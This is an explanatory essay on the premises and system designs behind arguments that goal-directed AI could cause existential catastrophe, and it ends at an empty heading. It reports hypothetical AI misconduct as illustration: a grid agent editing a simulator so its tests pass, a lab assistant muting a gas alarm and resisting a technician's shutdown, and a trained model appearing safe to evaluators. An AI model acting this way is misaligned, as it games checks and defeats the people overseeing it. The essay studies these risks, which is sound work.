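# Architectural assumptions behind arguments that goal-directed general AI would fail catastrophically

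## What the arguments claim and the terms they use

Many of the best-known arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity concern a machine that is both general and goal-directed. A general machine can work across most of the fields people work in. A goal-directed machine reliably steers towards certain outcomes and changes its actions when obstacles appear. According to these arguments, if such a machine were capable enough and its goal differed even slightly from what people intended, it would harm people on a vast scale because it was good at reaching that goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom published early versions of the argument in 2008 and 2012, and philosophers and computer scientists have since restated it as lists of premises and as theorems. The conclusion of each version depends on assumptions about how people build or train the machine.

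In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) illustrate the claim with an imaginary coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent acts at random, little happens, because even writing a change that the engineers would accept takes some skill. A far more capable agent is scored on keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count falls, but a catastrophic blackout becomes much more likely.

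In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) reserves "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. By this definition, a trading program that tries to make money but picks the wrong shares is mistaken rather than misaligned. False beliefs can also do damage. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) imagines a delivery drone with a harmless goal that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map is wrong. A more accurate picture of the world would make the drone safe, but would only make a misaligned system more effective.

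Misuse is a separate category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term for cases in which a person deliberately does harm with AI, for instance by developing a bioweapon. In these cases the software may work exactly as its designers intended. Accidents in narrow software can also kill many people. Carlsmith compares the damage to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up, whereas a misaligned planner might. The boundaries are not always sharp, and Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous way to tell a problem with objectives from other problems.

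The harm at issue is usually *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, which people could survive. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, thinks it very likely that a future in which humans had permanently lost power to systems they no longer controlled would count. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for a lesser disaster that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. Even a trillion dollars of losses, which Carlsmith equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, would fall far short of existential catastrophe, because humanity would still be in charge afterwards.

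### An agent in five parts

The machine in these arguments has an objective, a world model, a planner, a policy and a learning rule. These terms describe what the system does, and engineers need not have built a separate component for each.

The *objective* is what the assistant's choices aim at, here perhaps the number of experiments still running on Tuesday morning. The *world model* predicts the results of the assistant's possible actions. It might predict that a freezer will warm up within hours if its compressor stops, and that a technician who hears the gas alarm will cut the power to the whole bench. The *planner* generates possible plans, scores their predicted results against the objective and picks one, such as ordering more coolant, moving the samples, telephoning the technician or muting the alarm. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the assistant has observed to what it does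 next. In a system that plans afresh at every step, the planner's choices make up the policy. In a simpler system, the policy may be a learned habit that involves no search, such as switching to the backup freezer whenever the temperature rises. The *learning rule* changes the other parts based on results, so that after a spoiled batch the assistant predicts better or acts differently.

Suppose every part of the assistant works well except the objective. Whoever wrote it counted running experiments because they were easy to count, and forgot to add that a run should stop if gas is leaking. With a weak planner the omission may never matter. A strong planner with an accurate world model will find that muting the alarm removes a common cause of interruption. If it plans further ahead, it will also find that a technician who means to switch the assistant off threatens the count.

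Marklund and colleagues put this arrangement into symbols. Let r\*(o) be the value that the designer really places on an outcome o, and r̂(o) the value that the proxy, the objective actually in use, gives it. Let ρ\*(o | π) be the probability that policy π leads to outcome o in the real environment. The agent runs the policy that maximises

Σ ρ\*(o | π) r̂(o), summed over all outcomes o,

while the designer receives the same sum with r\* in place of r̂. Greater capability means better knowledge of ρ\*. It raises the proxy's sum and guarantees nothing about the designer's.

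Present systems fit this picture to varying degrees. Developers often stop training early and deploy a system with frozen parameters, so its learning rule no longer runs. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system is not explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective while in use, but leave open whether it might behave as if it were. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a language model is not much of an agent on its own. However, developers can place it inside a larger program that takes a user's objective in ordinary words, has the model draft a plan, then carries out the plan and revises it as feedback arrives.

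### Reward, utility and ways of learning

*Reward* is a number that a system receives, during training or while it runs, as a score of how well it did. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. Developers usually train the system to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They may write the reward by hand, for example one point for each experiment still running, or fit it to human judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people choose between pairs of outputs, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and developers derive the reward from that network.

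A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. An expected-utility maximiser multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. If a finished experiment is worth 1 and a ruined one 0, an option with a 90 per cent chance of success has an expected utility of 0.9. Reward also attaches numbers to how things go, but trainers assign it, whereas utility describes what the trained system's choices favour. Training on a reward need not produce a system whose utility function is that reward.

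*Model-free* RL adjusts the policy from the rewards that followed past actions. A laboratory assistant trained this way would switch freezers because switching had been rewarded before, without predicting anything about compressors. *Model-based* RL also learns a world model and plans with it. It can therefore choose an action it has never tried, which brings it closer to the machine the catastrophe arguments describe.

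Developers begin building a large language model with *pretraining*, in which they train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing. This is a form of *imitative learning*, which trains a system to predict what people would say or do and then to output that prediction. Marklund and colleagues contrast imitative objectives, which score actions by their likeness to what a person did, with *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes however they came about. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward a cure, but can't supply the actions to copy. On Marklund and colleagues' account, these objectives are also dangerous because they leave such a wide range of strategies open to the agent. In practice, developers combine the methods by pretraining a model and then applying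 RL, often with a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained version.

### The argument in five premises

Authors divide the argument in different ways. Carlsmith uses six premises, and two of them ask whether capable planning systems will be feasible by 2070 and whether there will be strong incentives to build them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds a separate claim that some systems will be aware that they are AI systems, and of whether they are in training or in use. The version here keeps to the steps that depend most on how a system works:

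1. The system plans towards outcomes.
2. Its choices fit a stable goal.
3. Training leaves that goal wrong.
4. Most wrong goals make power and survival useful.
5. People cannot correct the failure in time.

If all five are true of a sufficiently capable system, it will have a reason to take power from people and a good chance of keeping it.

Premise 1 requires a world model and a planner, or a network in which training has produced something equivalent. A purely reactive system does not satisfy it. Premise 2 requires that the same goal explain what the system does in different settings and at different times. Authors differ in how much they assume here. Tarsney assumes an expected-utility maximiser, while Carlsmith tries to avoid relying on utility maximisation and requires only that a system use a model of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives.

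Premise 3 is a claim about training, and much depends on what "wrong" means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned on common definitions but would threaten nobody. The argument needs a system that would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goal, either because it gives that harm far too little weight or because it values some other aim so highly that the aim outweighs the harm. A "slightly" wrong goal therefore supports the argument only if a small error in what the designer wrote becomes a large fault in what the system is prepared to do. The laboratory assistant shows how this could happen, since a single missing clause about gas matters more as the planner gets better, but it does not show that this usually will happen.

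Premise 4 assumes that the system's goals extend far enough into the future for extra resources to help. Thorstad argues that even then, "power would help" does not imply "the system will pursue power to a catastrophic degree". Premise 5 depends on the people and institutions around the machine as well as on the machine. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related objection to Premise 5, arguing that the usefulness of self-preservation does not establish that shutting a system down would be catastrophically difficult unless stronger premises are added and defended.

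Each premise carries its own assumption about how the system is built or trained, or about the setting in which it runs, so an objection to one weakens the argument only at that premise. If a capable system turns out to work by imitating people, premise 1 may be false of it, but that leaves open whether training gives the right goals to systems that do plan. If operators can always switch a system off, premises 1 to 4 could still be true, but the result would be a series of expensive failures rather than a catastrophe. Refuting one premise does not prove safety either. Carlsmith points out that a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, for instance if people built such systems out of curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so.

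### Possible, likely by default, almost certain

People who accept all five premises may still disagree about how strongly to state the conclusion. The claim that catastrophe is *possible* requires only that the premises could all be true together of some system that people might build. The claim that it is *likely by default* requires each premise to hold for most systems that ordinary methods produce when nobody takes special precautions. The claim that it is *almost certain* requires each premise to hold with hardly any exceptions, and premise 5 to hold despite everything that people might try once they recognise the danger. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. For the overall chance to reach 95 per cent, each premise needs about 99 per cent.

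Carlsmith gave his six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each conditional on those before it, which multiply to about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. Without the first two premises, which concern feasibility and incentives, the product is about 10 per cent. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He warned against relying on any of these numbers, because plausible low and high inputs moved the original result between roughly 1 and 40 per cent, and because people who estimate long chains of premises tend to treat the premises as less correlated than they are. A 5 or 10 per cent risk is alarming, but it does not make catastrophe likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls the argument that misaligned artificial general intelligence would lead to a takeover credible, but does not claim that it is established as sound.

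Tarsney defines "by default" precisely. An agent pursues a given means by default if it would more likely than not do so with a utility function drawn at random, favouring no outcome over another. Developers do not draw goals at random, so to extend the argument to real systems, Tarsney adds that intelligence does not determine an agent's ultimate goals, and that it is hard to be sure before deployment that training has removed an unwanted tendency. These claims support only the modest conclusion that nobody should be extremely confident the tendency is gone. Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to remove.

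The strongest position comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". This claim requires premises that hold for nearly all such systems, and MIRI does consider such a system "very likely" to be goal-oriented and "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals.

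Marklund and colleagues prove that, for a fully informed optimiser to perform above a safety threshold on average, its proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about what the designer values. Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become harder to single out. For the grid agent, they suggest that 1/p might run to millions or billions, which would put the required information far out of reach. The main theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences don't fit the second assumption, since learning that people dislike one blackout tells you something about how they would value the next. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups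 of similar outcomes but not between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement may stay just as large. They also prove that, under mild conditions, limiting how hard the agent optimises can make an imperfect proxy better than no agent at all. The theorems assume premises 1 and 2, so they cannot settle whether real training produces a system that satisfies those premises.

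## Which systems different authors have in mind

Whether training produces a planner with a stable goal depends on the system in question, and authors writing about goal-directed AI have had at least seven in mind. Some exist only as definitions, while others come with a training procedure much like the ones companies use. Shah's slide presentation *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* splits any account of such a system into a development model, which explains how people come to build it, and a risk model, which explains how it then causes a catastrophe. The slide for the best-known system, the utility maximiser, has two question marks in place of a development model.

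### Agents defined by what they maximise

Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would tend to improve themselves unless someone explicitly counteracted the tendency, and that self-improving systems would then come to represent their goals as utility functions. His talk *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) explains why with the example of a chess program whose designers also want it to play checkers. Before each action, the program has to decide how much a game of chess is worth against a game of checkers, and a utility function puts both on one scale. Bostrom wrote more loosely of "final goals", arguing that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal and that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. Neither argument relies on a particular training method, so their conclusions are very broad, but nobody can check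 them against a training run without adding an account of where the goals come from.

AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is completely explicit by comparison. It joins reinforcement learning to a rule for prediction that gives simpler explanations more weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent as a single equation, which is easier to read in two parts:

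aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The agent runs for m cycles and is now in cycle k. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o, such as a camera image, and a reward r. The action it chooses now is aₖ, and rₖ + … + rₘ is its total reward from now through cycle m. The symbols in brackets after each "max" and Σ show what that step ranges over, and "arg max" picks the action that makes everything to its right largest. Each program q is one guess about how the world works. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Given q and a list of actions, U produces the observations and rewards that would follow if the guess were right. W adds up the weights of the guesses that match both the history so far and the future under consideration. ℓ(q) is the program's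 length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

The calculation starts from the final cycle. For every possible history up to that point, AIXI averages the total reward over whatever might happen next, using the weights W, and picks the best last action. It then does the same for the cycle before, assuming it will choose its last action that way, and works back to the present. Hutter describes this as a search through the agent's entire life up to its death. AIXI has no separate training phase. It learns by dropping any program whose predictions turn out to be false.

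No computer can run this calculation. Finding W requires knowing which of infinitely many programs give the right output, and *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that there is no way to determine whether a given program will ever halt. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls this AIXI's major drawback. His 2012 article describes AIXI as "limit-computable", which means that an ordinary computer could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved that AIXI is not limit-computable by default, although a version that comes within a small margin of the best expected reward is. Computers can run cruder approximations, and according to Hutter, one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial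 and error, without being given the rules.

Hutter calls the theory complete because every action follows once someone has fixed the universal machine U, the lifetime, and the sets of possible actions and perceptions. However, the rewards come from outside, and the equation does not determine what earns them. AIXI's measured intelligence can also depend heavily on the choice of U. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI can score close to the minimum on an intelligence measure that uses a different universal machine from its own. AIXI may never explore enough to overcome a bad initial bias.

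*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, also points out that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. An argument about a machine that understands itself as a piece of hardware therefore needs more than the basic theory, and the report cites a 2025 extension that addresses the problem. Hutter did speculate that a robot with an AIXI brain might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later based a full argument on a related reward-seeking agent.

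### Systems defined by what they can do

Carlsmith's report covers any system with three properties, regardless of how it was built. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey by researchers at DeepMind, sets out his definitions. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of important tasks, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military and business strategy. It has *agentic planning* if it pursues objectives by planning with a model of the world. This does not require a literal planning algorithm, and human thought would qualify. It has *strategic awareness* if its model of the world covers the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

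With these definitions, Carlsmith's argument still applies if the technology changes. The reviewers see weaknesses in the same definitions, because Carlsmith doesn't explain how such a system comes about and it may be hard to tell whether a complex network is planning in his sense.

MIRI also defines the system it has in mind by its behaviour. *The Problem* calls a system goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its tactics whenever an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. MIRI argues that long tasks in a surprising world require both traits, because a system will not finish if it cannot get round obstacles or stops pursuing its goal when it meets them. On this view, solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour.

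Stockfish illustrates the behaviour well, but its programmers wrote both its search procedure and its criterion for winning. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to come from a different process, in which developers "grow" a network by deep learning and end up with unpredictable proxies for the goals they trained for. It compares this to human evolution, which produced a taste for sugar and fat rather than a desire for good nutrition. *The Problem* leaves the network's internal design open. A system could persist in finishing each task it receives without carrying any goal from one task to the next. That would not satisfy premise 2 of the catastrophe argument, which requires a stable goal.

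### Models trained on text and then on feedback

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 scenario follows a single model, Alex. A company pretrains Alex, trains it further with human feedback on many kinds of tasks, and later runs many copies of it to automate research and development. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, Cotra assumes that companies race to build powerful models, that this training method keeps working until models can advance science on their own, and that companies take only the most basic and obvious precautions against an AI takeover.

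Under these assumptions, Alex becomes a creative planner with open-ended, long-term goals. It also learns that it is a machine-learning model, how its developers trained it and how its evaluators think. Appearing safe then earns reward whether or not Alex is safe, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what Alex will do once people's control weakens. Cotra does not commit to a view of what Alex wants. It might want reward or something else instilled by training, but in both cases permanent control over its own time and resources would help it get what it wants. The reviewers praise Cotra for being clear about her assumptions, but add that the training method may be an unnecessary detail, since a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat however it was trained. If they are right, most of the danger comes from the step at which feedback turns a text predictor into a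 long-term planner.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, examine that step more closely. They complain that earlier authors mostly argued in abstract terms taken from classical AI, and they commit themselves to one development path. A company pretrains a single large network, then tunes it on many kinds of computer-based task by model-free RL, with a reward function fitted to human feedback. Training ends before the system goes into use. They count such a network as planning towards *internally represented goals* if it meets three conditions:

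1. It contains internal representations of broad features of its surroundings that it is able to affect.
2. It also represents forecasts of how those features would turn out under different plans.
3. It regularly relies on both when it acts, and picks whatever it expects to bring about the results it favours.

A network can meet all three conditions without containing a separate planning module. They write that how far existing networks of this kind do so is "an important open question". One piece of evidence is a game-playing agent with particular neurons that became active when an opponent took its flag. This finding is relevant to the first condition but not the third. They expect the third to hold increasingly often because planning makes good use of limited data and helps with long tasks, which gives developers reason to choose designs that allow it.

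### A planner assembled from learned parts

Steven Byrnes described a more specific design in his 2021 post *My AGI Threat Model*. Three of its parts learn: a world model, a value function that rates whatever the world model represents, and a planner that looks for actions leading to highly rated results. Programmers write the code for the fourth part, a reward calculator. Rewards adjust the value function, which guides the planner. Engineers call this arrangement *actor-critic*, with the planner as the actor and the value function as the critic. Byrnes expected this design partly because it extends existing programs such as MuZero, which plans with a model it has learned, and partly because he thinks the human brain works roughly this way.

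In Byrnes's design, the three learning parts start from random settings and never stop learning. Suppose the value function rates inventing a better microscope highly, and the planner computes that this would require a smaller laser. The value function must then learn to rate the smaller laser highly too, or the system cannot break its problem into steps. Byrnes considers this kind of continued learning unavoidable in a generally capable system.

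His machine can go wrong because the reward calculator and the value function evaluate different things. The reward calculator might check only whether answers to mathematics problems are correct, while the value function rates any concept in the world model, including ones the reward calculator cannot evaluate. Many value functions will fit the same record of rewards. For example, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying produce the same rewards if the trainers only penalise the lies they catch. The learning rule may also credit the wrong cause, as when someone on a date mistakes the first symptoms of flu for love. Even a correct goal can shift when the system learns more. An agent that aims to do what its programmer wants may later discover that the programmer wants contradictory things.

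Byrnes imagines a programmer who very much wants to solve climate change and tries to build a system that does whatever she wants. If the system's goal is slightly distorted, it could want to solve climate change for its own sake and resist her when she changes her mind. Because the system keeps learning while in use, this failure might appear after seven years of scrupulously helpful behaviour. Byrnes also assumes that more and more groups will be able to train such systems, and that outsiders will find this hard to monitor or prevent.

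### The machines compared

| Machine | What fixes its objective | How it plans | How people train it | What the account leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximiser (Omohundro, Bostrom) | A utility function or final goal, taken as given | Chooses the means that best serve the goal | Not stated | Where the goal comes from and how anyone would build the system |
| AIXI (Hutter) | Total reward from outside | Exhaustive search to the end of its life | No separate training; it drops guesses that experience contradicts | What earns reward; which universal machine to use |
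| System with three properties (Carlsmith) | Any objectives that its plans pursue | Any process that uses a model of the world | Not stated | How the system and its objectives arise |
| Alex (Cotra) | Training, with an uncertain result | Learns to plan creatively for the long term | Pretraining, then human feedback on diverse tasks | Which goal it ends up with |
| Tuned network (Ngo and colleagues) | Goals that form inside the network | Learned, possibly without a separate planner | Pretraining, then model-free RL from human feedback; frozen in use | How far real networks plan in this way |
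| Actor-critic agent (Byrnes) | A learned value function, shaped by a written reward | Planner built in by design | Model-based RL that continues in use | Which reward function, if any, would be safe |
| Superintelligence (MIRI) | Unpredictable stand-ins for the training targets | Flexible and persistent pursuit of long-term outcomes | Deep learning "grows" it | Internal design |

The arguments differ most in how they explain where the system's goal comes from. If programmers write the goal, they can read it back, and the danger is that they left something out, as in the earlier example of the laboratory assistant whose goal had no clause about gas. If training produces the goal, programmers can't find it by reading the code, so the argument needs a further claim about which goals training tends to produce. Experiments can support or undermine that claim. Byrnes's agent can fail in either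 way, because programmers write its reward and training shapes its values.

The systems fall into different groups when sorted by whether they were designed to plan. AIXI and Byrnes's agent were, so premise 1, that the system plans towards outcomes, is true of them by construction. Byrnes calls the long debate about what counts as goal-directed "moot" for his agent. For Alex and the tuned network, premise 1 is a prediction about what training will produce.

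Shah defends this prediction in an argument first published in the DeepMind review. He treats training as an enormous search through possible programs that keeps whatever scores better. A program that listed every plan, predicted the results and carried out the best one would score well on difficult tasks, so a long enough search should find something that approximates it. But the full program would need far too much computation. Shah's key uncertainty is what a practical approximation would look like and whether it would be dangerous in the same way. The reviewers wanted more argument that the search would find this kind of reasoning at all.

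Because of these differences, a result about one machine may not apply to another. A theorem about AIXI's search doesn't show that a network trained on text will search. If experiments showed that today's language models follow learned habits and hardly plan, Byrnes could still be right about a future actor-critic agent.

### How the DeepMind reviewers sorted ten accounts

*Threat Model Literature Review* sorts ten accounts of AI catastrophe by the technical cause of the misalignment and by the path from there to disaster. The two technical causes are *specification gaming*, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, and *goal misgeneralisation*, in which it performs well in training but competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Five accounts involve both causes, including Carlsmith's, Cotra's and an earlier version of Ngo's. Two rely on goal misgeneralisation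 alone, and one, by Cohen and colleagues, relies on specification gaming alone.

In eight of the ten accounts, a misaligned system that seeks power causes the catastrophe, though the accounts disagree about how the system came to have the wrong goal. In the other two, specification gaming leads to disaster through the interaction of many systems. One describes automated companies that compete to raise production until they use up resources that people need to live. In the other, by Paul Christiano, AI systems pursue easily measured targets until human values no longer steer society. The reviewers analysed Christiano's story without power-seeking because that made it most distinct, but they note that his later comments suggest he had imagined some. On that reading, nine of the ten accounts would involve power-seeking.

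Counting the accounts that agree overstates the evidence, because several borrow from one another and none reports an observed catastrophe. The reviewers say they judged each account's strengths and weaknesses by how well it would help researchers choose projects, so their comments are not an overall verdict on its truth. Some readers dispute the categories. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* objects that the classification is too coarse about technical causes in some of the accounts.

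### Leading systems in late 2026

Developers pretrain the leading systems on internet-scale text and then apply RL. Some of the reward still comes from human judgements, but when a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on a program, developers can also reward success directly. In use, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it acts. A surrounding program, called *scaffolding*, lets it run code, search for information, read the results and try again, sometimes for many hours.

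Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements such as converting a 500,000-line code base from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and drafting repairs for them.

These systems fit the training column of the table best. They go through the same broad stages as Alex and the tuned network of Ngo and colleagues, although both accounts use only human feedback at a stage where developers now also use task outcomes. They fit Byrnes's design less well, since they start from human text and their parameters usually stay fixed in use. Byrnes argued that a system needs continued learning to refer back to an idea it picked up in conversation. Current models can do this without changing their parameters, because the conversation remains in their input. His broader worry may still have some force, as Genewein and colleagues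 list continual learning as a clear limitation of today's models, along with very long texts and robust planning. In 2026 Byrnes returned to the question of how far imitation can take such systems.

The planning column fits only in part. The written reasoning and the scaffolding both produce explicit, readable plans, but these may not reflect everything that determines the model's next action. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's method of prediction. AIXI's search for the best action has no such clear counterpart. They consider it an open question how far scaffolding supplies one, or how far RL teaches a network to make such decisions implicitly. They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished model. AIXI is a learning procedure, so it should be compared with a network's design and training method together.

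Advanced capability and strategic awareness, two of Carlsmith's properties, are easier to assess than the objective. Genewein and colleagues consider current models "already superhuman in many respects", though not yet general enough to match a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability requires only some set of important tasks, so the leading systems may already meet it. It is less clear whether they have strategic awareness. A network trained on so much human writing can describe how people gain and keep power, but this doesn't show that it uses that knowledge when it chooses its own actions.

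Published information is not enough to determine what belongs in the objective column. A company can disclose a model's instructions and the broad kinds of reward it used, and the user's request shows what the system was supposed to do. None of this shows whether the network itself has come to favour certain outcomes. Long projects such as the code conversion are evidence that a system can persist within a task set by a person, which is much of what MIRI means by goal-oriented behaviour. They do not show whether any aim carries over from one task to the next.

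## Planning: choosing the best plan over a long period

According to premise 1 of the catastrophe argument, the system plans towards outcomes. In its simplest form, planning is a loop. If P is the set of plans that the system proposes, M(p) is the outcome that its world model predicts for plan p, and S is the rule that scores outcomes, the system chooses

the p in P for which S(M(p)) is largest.

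It then carries out the first step, looks at the result and goes round the loop again.

Suppose ten experiments are running in the laboratory from the earlier example, and the assistant's score is the number still running on Tuesday morning. On Monday night a sensor detects a small gas leak, and the assistant considers three plans. It predicts that if it does nothing, a technician will hear the alarm and cut the power, leaving four experiments running. If it moves the samples to another bench, it predicts that eight will keep running. If it mutes the alarm, it predicts that nobody will come and all ten will keep running, so it chooses that plan.

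A planner would have moved the samples if it had not considered the alarm, or if its world model had not included what alarms are for. A scoring rule that gave enough weight to the gas would have ranked muting the alarm last. A more capable planner is less likely to overlook the alarm, but its scoring rule still leaves out the gas.

### Whether the danger lies in the plans themselves

Richard Ngo, later the lead author of the 2024 paper on tuned networks, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how far this problem extends in a series of online conversations in September 2021. Yudkowsky argued that "it is the search itself that is dangerous when it's a strong enough search", and that people mistakenly look for the danger in details of how a machine thinks.

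To make the point, he described a paperclip maximiser that has no desires and does no reasoning. It is a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If tiny robots that killed the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine might well emit the instructions for building them. The robots' effect is a fact about the world, which a strong enough planner could discover by calculation.

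Soares restated the argument using the example of a plan for founding a company. If the plan made its owner rich almost every time anyone followed it, it would have to include good ways of noticing competitors, finding their weak points and recovering from setbacks. These methods would work just as well for some other purpose, so the plan's reliability is no evidence that its purpose is good. Soares added that people would want such a plan to overcome every obstacle except their own attempts to stop or redirect it, which he considered an unnatural requirement.

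Ngo accepted much of this for extremely capable systems. He was more interested in the first systems to surpass people at research, which he thought might understand the world very well without being much inclined to act on it. For example, an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better than any human mathematician without having goals about anything outside mathematics. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system would plausibly be much easier to build safely, but doubted that theorems alone could save anyone from catastrophe.

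Ngo then proposed a planner that only answers hypothetical questions. Given a description of a situation and a goal, it writes a plan that would work there. It reasons about consequences but does not choose its answer in order to bring anything about. Yudkowsky thought that this system, if anyone could build it, would be somewhat safer. But he said it would be "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous kind, because an operator could describe the real world to it and carry out the answer. A plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the hypothetical case might do the same in the real one. Soares pointed out that describing a plan still differs from executing it, and Yudkowsky agreed.

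Ngo also asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99 per cent of its effort on the task and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a designer of nanomachines that spent 1 per cent of its time working out how to kill its operators would be lethal. He said the fraction would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how to kill them. He also doubted that the system would separate the two kinds of thinking, since both are ways of reaching the outcome it is pursuing.

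Soares's argument is convincing for plans that must succeed against intelligent opposition, but much weaker for tasks like proving a theorem, where there is no opponent. It therefore leaves open how much useful work requires the dangerous kind of plan. Yudkowsky's answer depended on a further belief that whoever first builds advanced AI must use it for a "pivotal act" drastic enough to prevent anyone else from destroying the world. His stand-in example was a swarm of nanomachines that melts every graphics processor on Earth. As Shah put it in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), on this view an AI that destroys the world and one that saves it must both produce high-impact plans.

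Ngo suggested less drastic uses, such as monitoring AI projects closely enough for rival governments to trust one another, or producing evidence that would persuade leaders to slow down. Yudkowsky considered the monitoring politically unrealistic and the persuasion a form of superhuman manipulation. A reader who is more hopeful about politics can accept Yudkowsky's claims about powerful plans and still doubt that anyone needs such plans.

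Ngo complained that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on one very abstract idea. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the field's record, in which AIs had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected. The leading systems of 2026 give Ngo's side some support, since they began as text predictors and now carry out long engineering projects. However, developers have also trained them on the results of their actions, so they are no longer a clear example of ability without planning.

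### Why the winning plan is overrated

A planner whose scoring errors are unbiased will still tend to choose plans that it has overrated, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Suppose every plan is really worth 0, and each score is off by an independent random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner chooses the plan with the highest score, which will usually have a large error in its favour. The winning score averages about 1.5 with 10 plans, about 3.2 with 1,000 and about 4.9 with a million. The chosen plan is still worth 0, so the more plans the planner compares, the more it overrates the one it chooses.

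The curse alone does not make search harmful. If the plans' true values also vary, with the same spread as the errors, the best-scoring plan out of 1,000 has a true value of about 2.3 on average, and the best out of a million about 3.4. The plan's score is on average twice its true value in both cases, but the longer search still finds a better plan.

Choosing an overrated plan leads to catastrophe only if two more conditions hold. The system must be able to think of harmful plans and carry them out, and the scoring errors must favour those plans. If one plan in a thousand is harmful and the errors are unrelated to harm, the winner is harmful one time in a thousand, however long the search. Now suppose the scoring rule leaves out whatever makes those plans harmful, so that they score 2 points higher on average while the harmless plans are still worth 0. With 1,000 plans, one of them harmful,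 the harmful plan wins about 12 per cent of the time. With a million plans, 1,000 of them harmful, a harmful one wins roughly 80 per cent of the time. The share of harmful plans is the same in both cases, but the flaw in the scoring has a much larger effect when the search is longer.

The gas alarm is an error of this kind, because muting it scores well only if the scoring rule ignores the gas. Such errors won't necessarily favour harm in general. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a case in which they apparently don't. If developers push reinforcement learning from human feedback too hard, the language model finds strange outputs that the reward network overrates. These tend to be gibberish, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over, so the model becomes less capable but does no harm.

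Byrnes worries about systems that learn nearly all their behaviour by RL and can carry out long plans that work the first time, and he expects a different result from them. He thinks that if such a system exploits a flaw in its reward, it will do so competently. This is a prediction about machines that do not yet exist, but the contrast shows that a flawed score becomes dangerous only if the plans that exploit it also work in the real world.

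### Settling for less than the best

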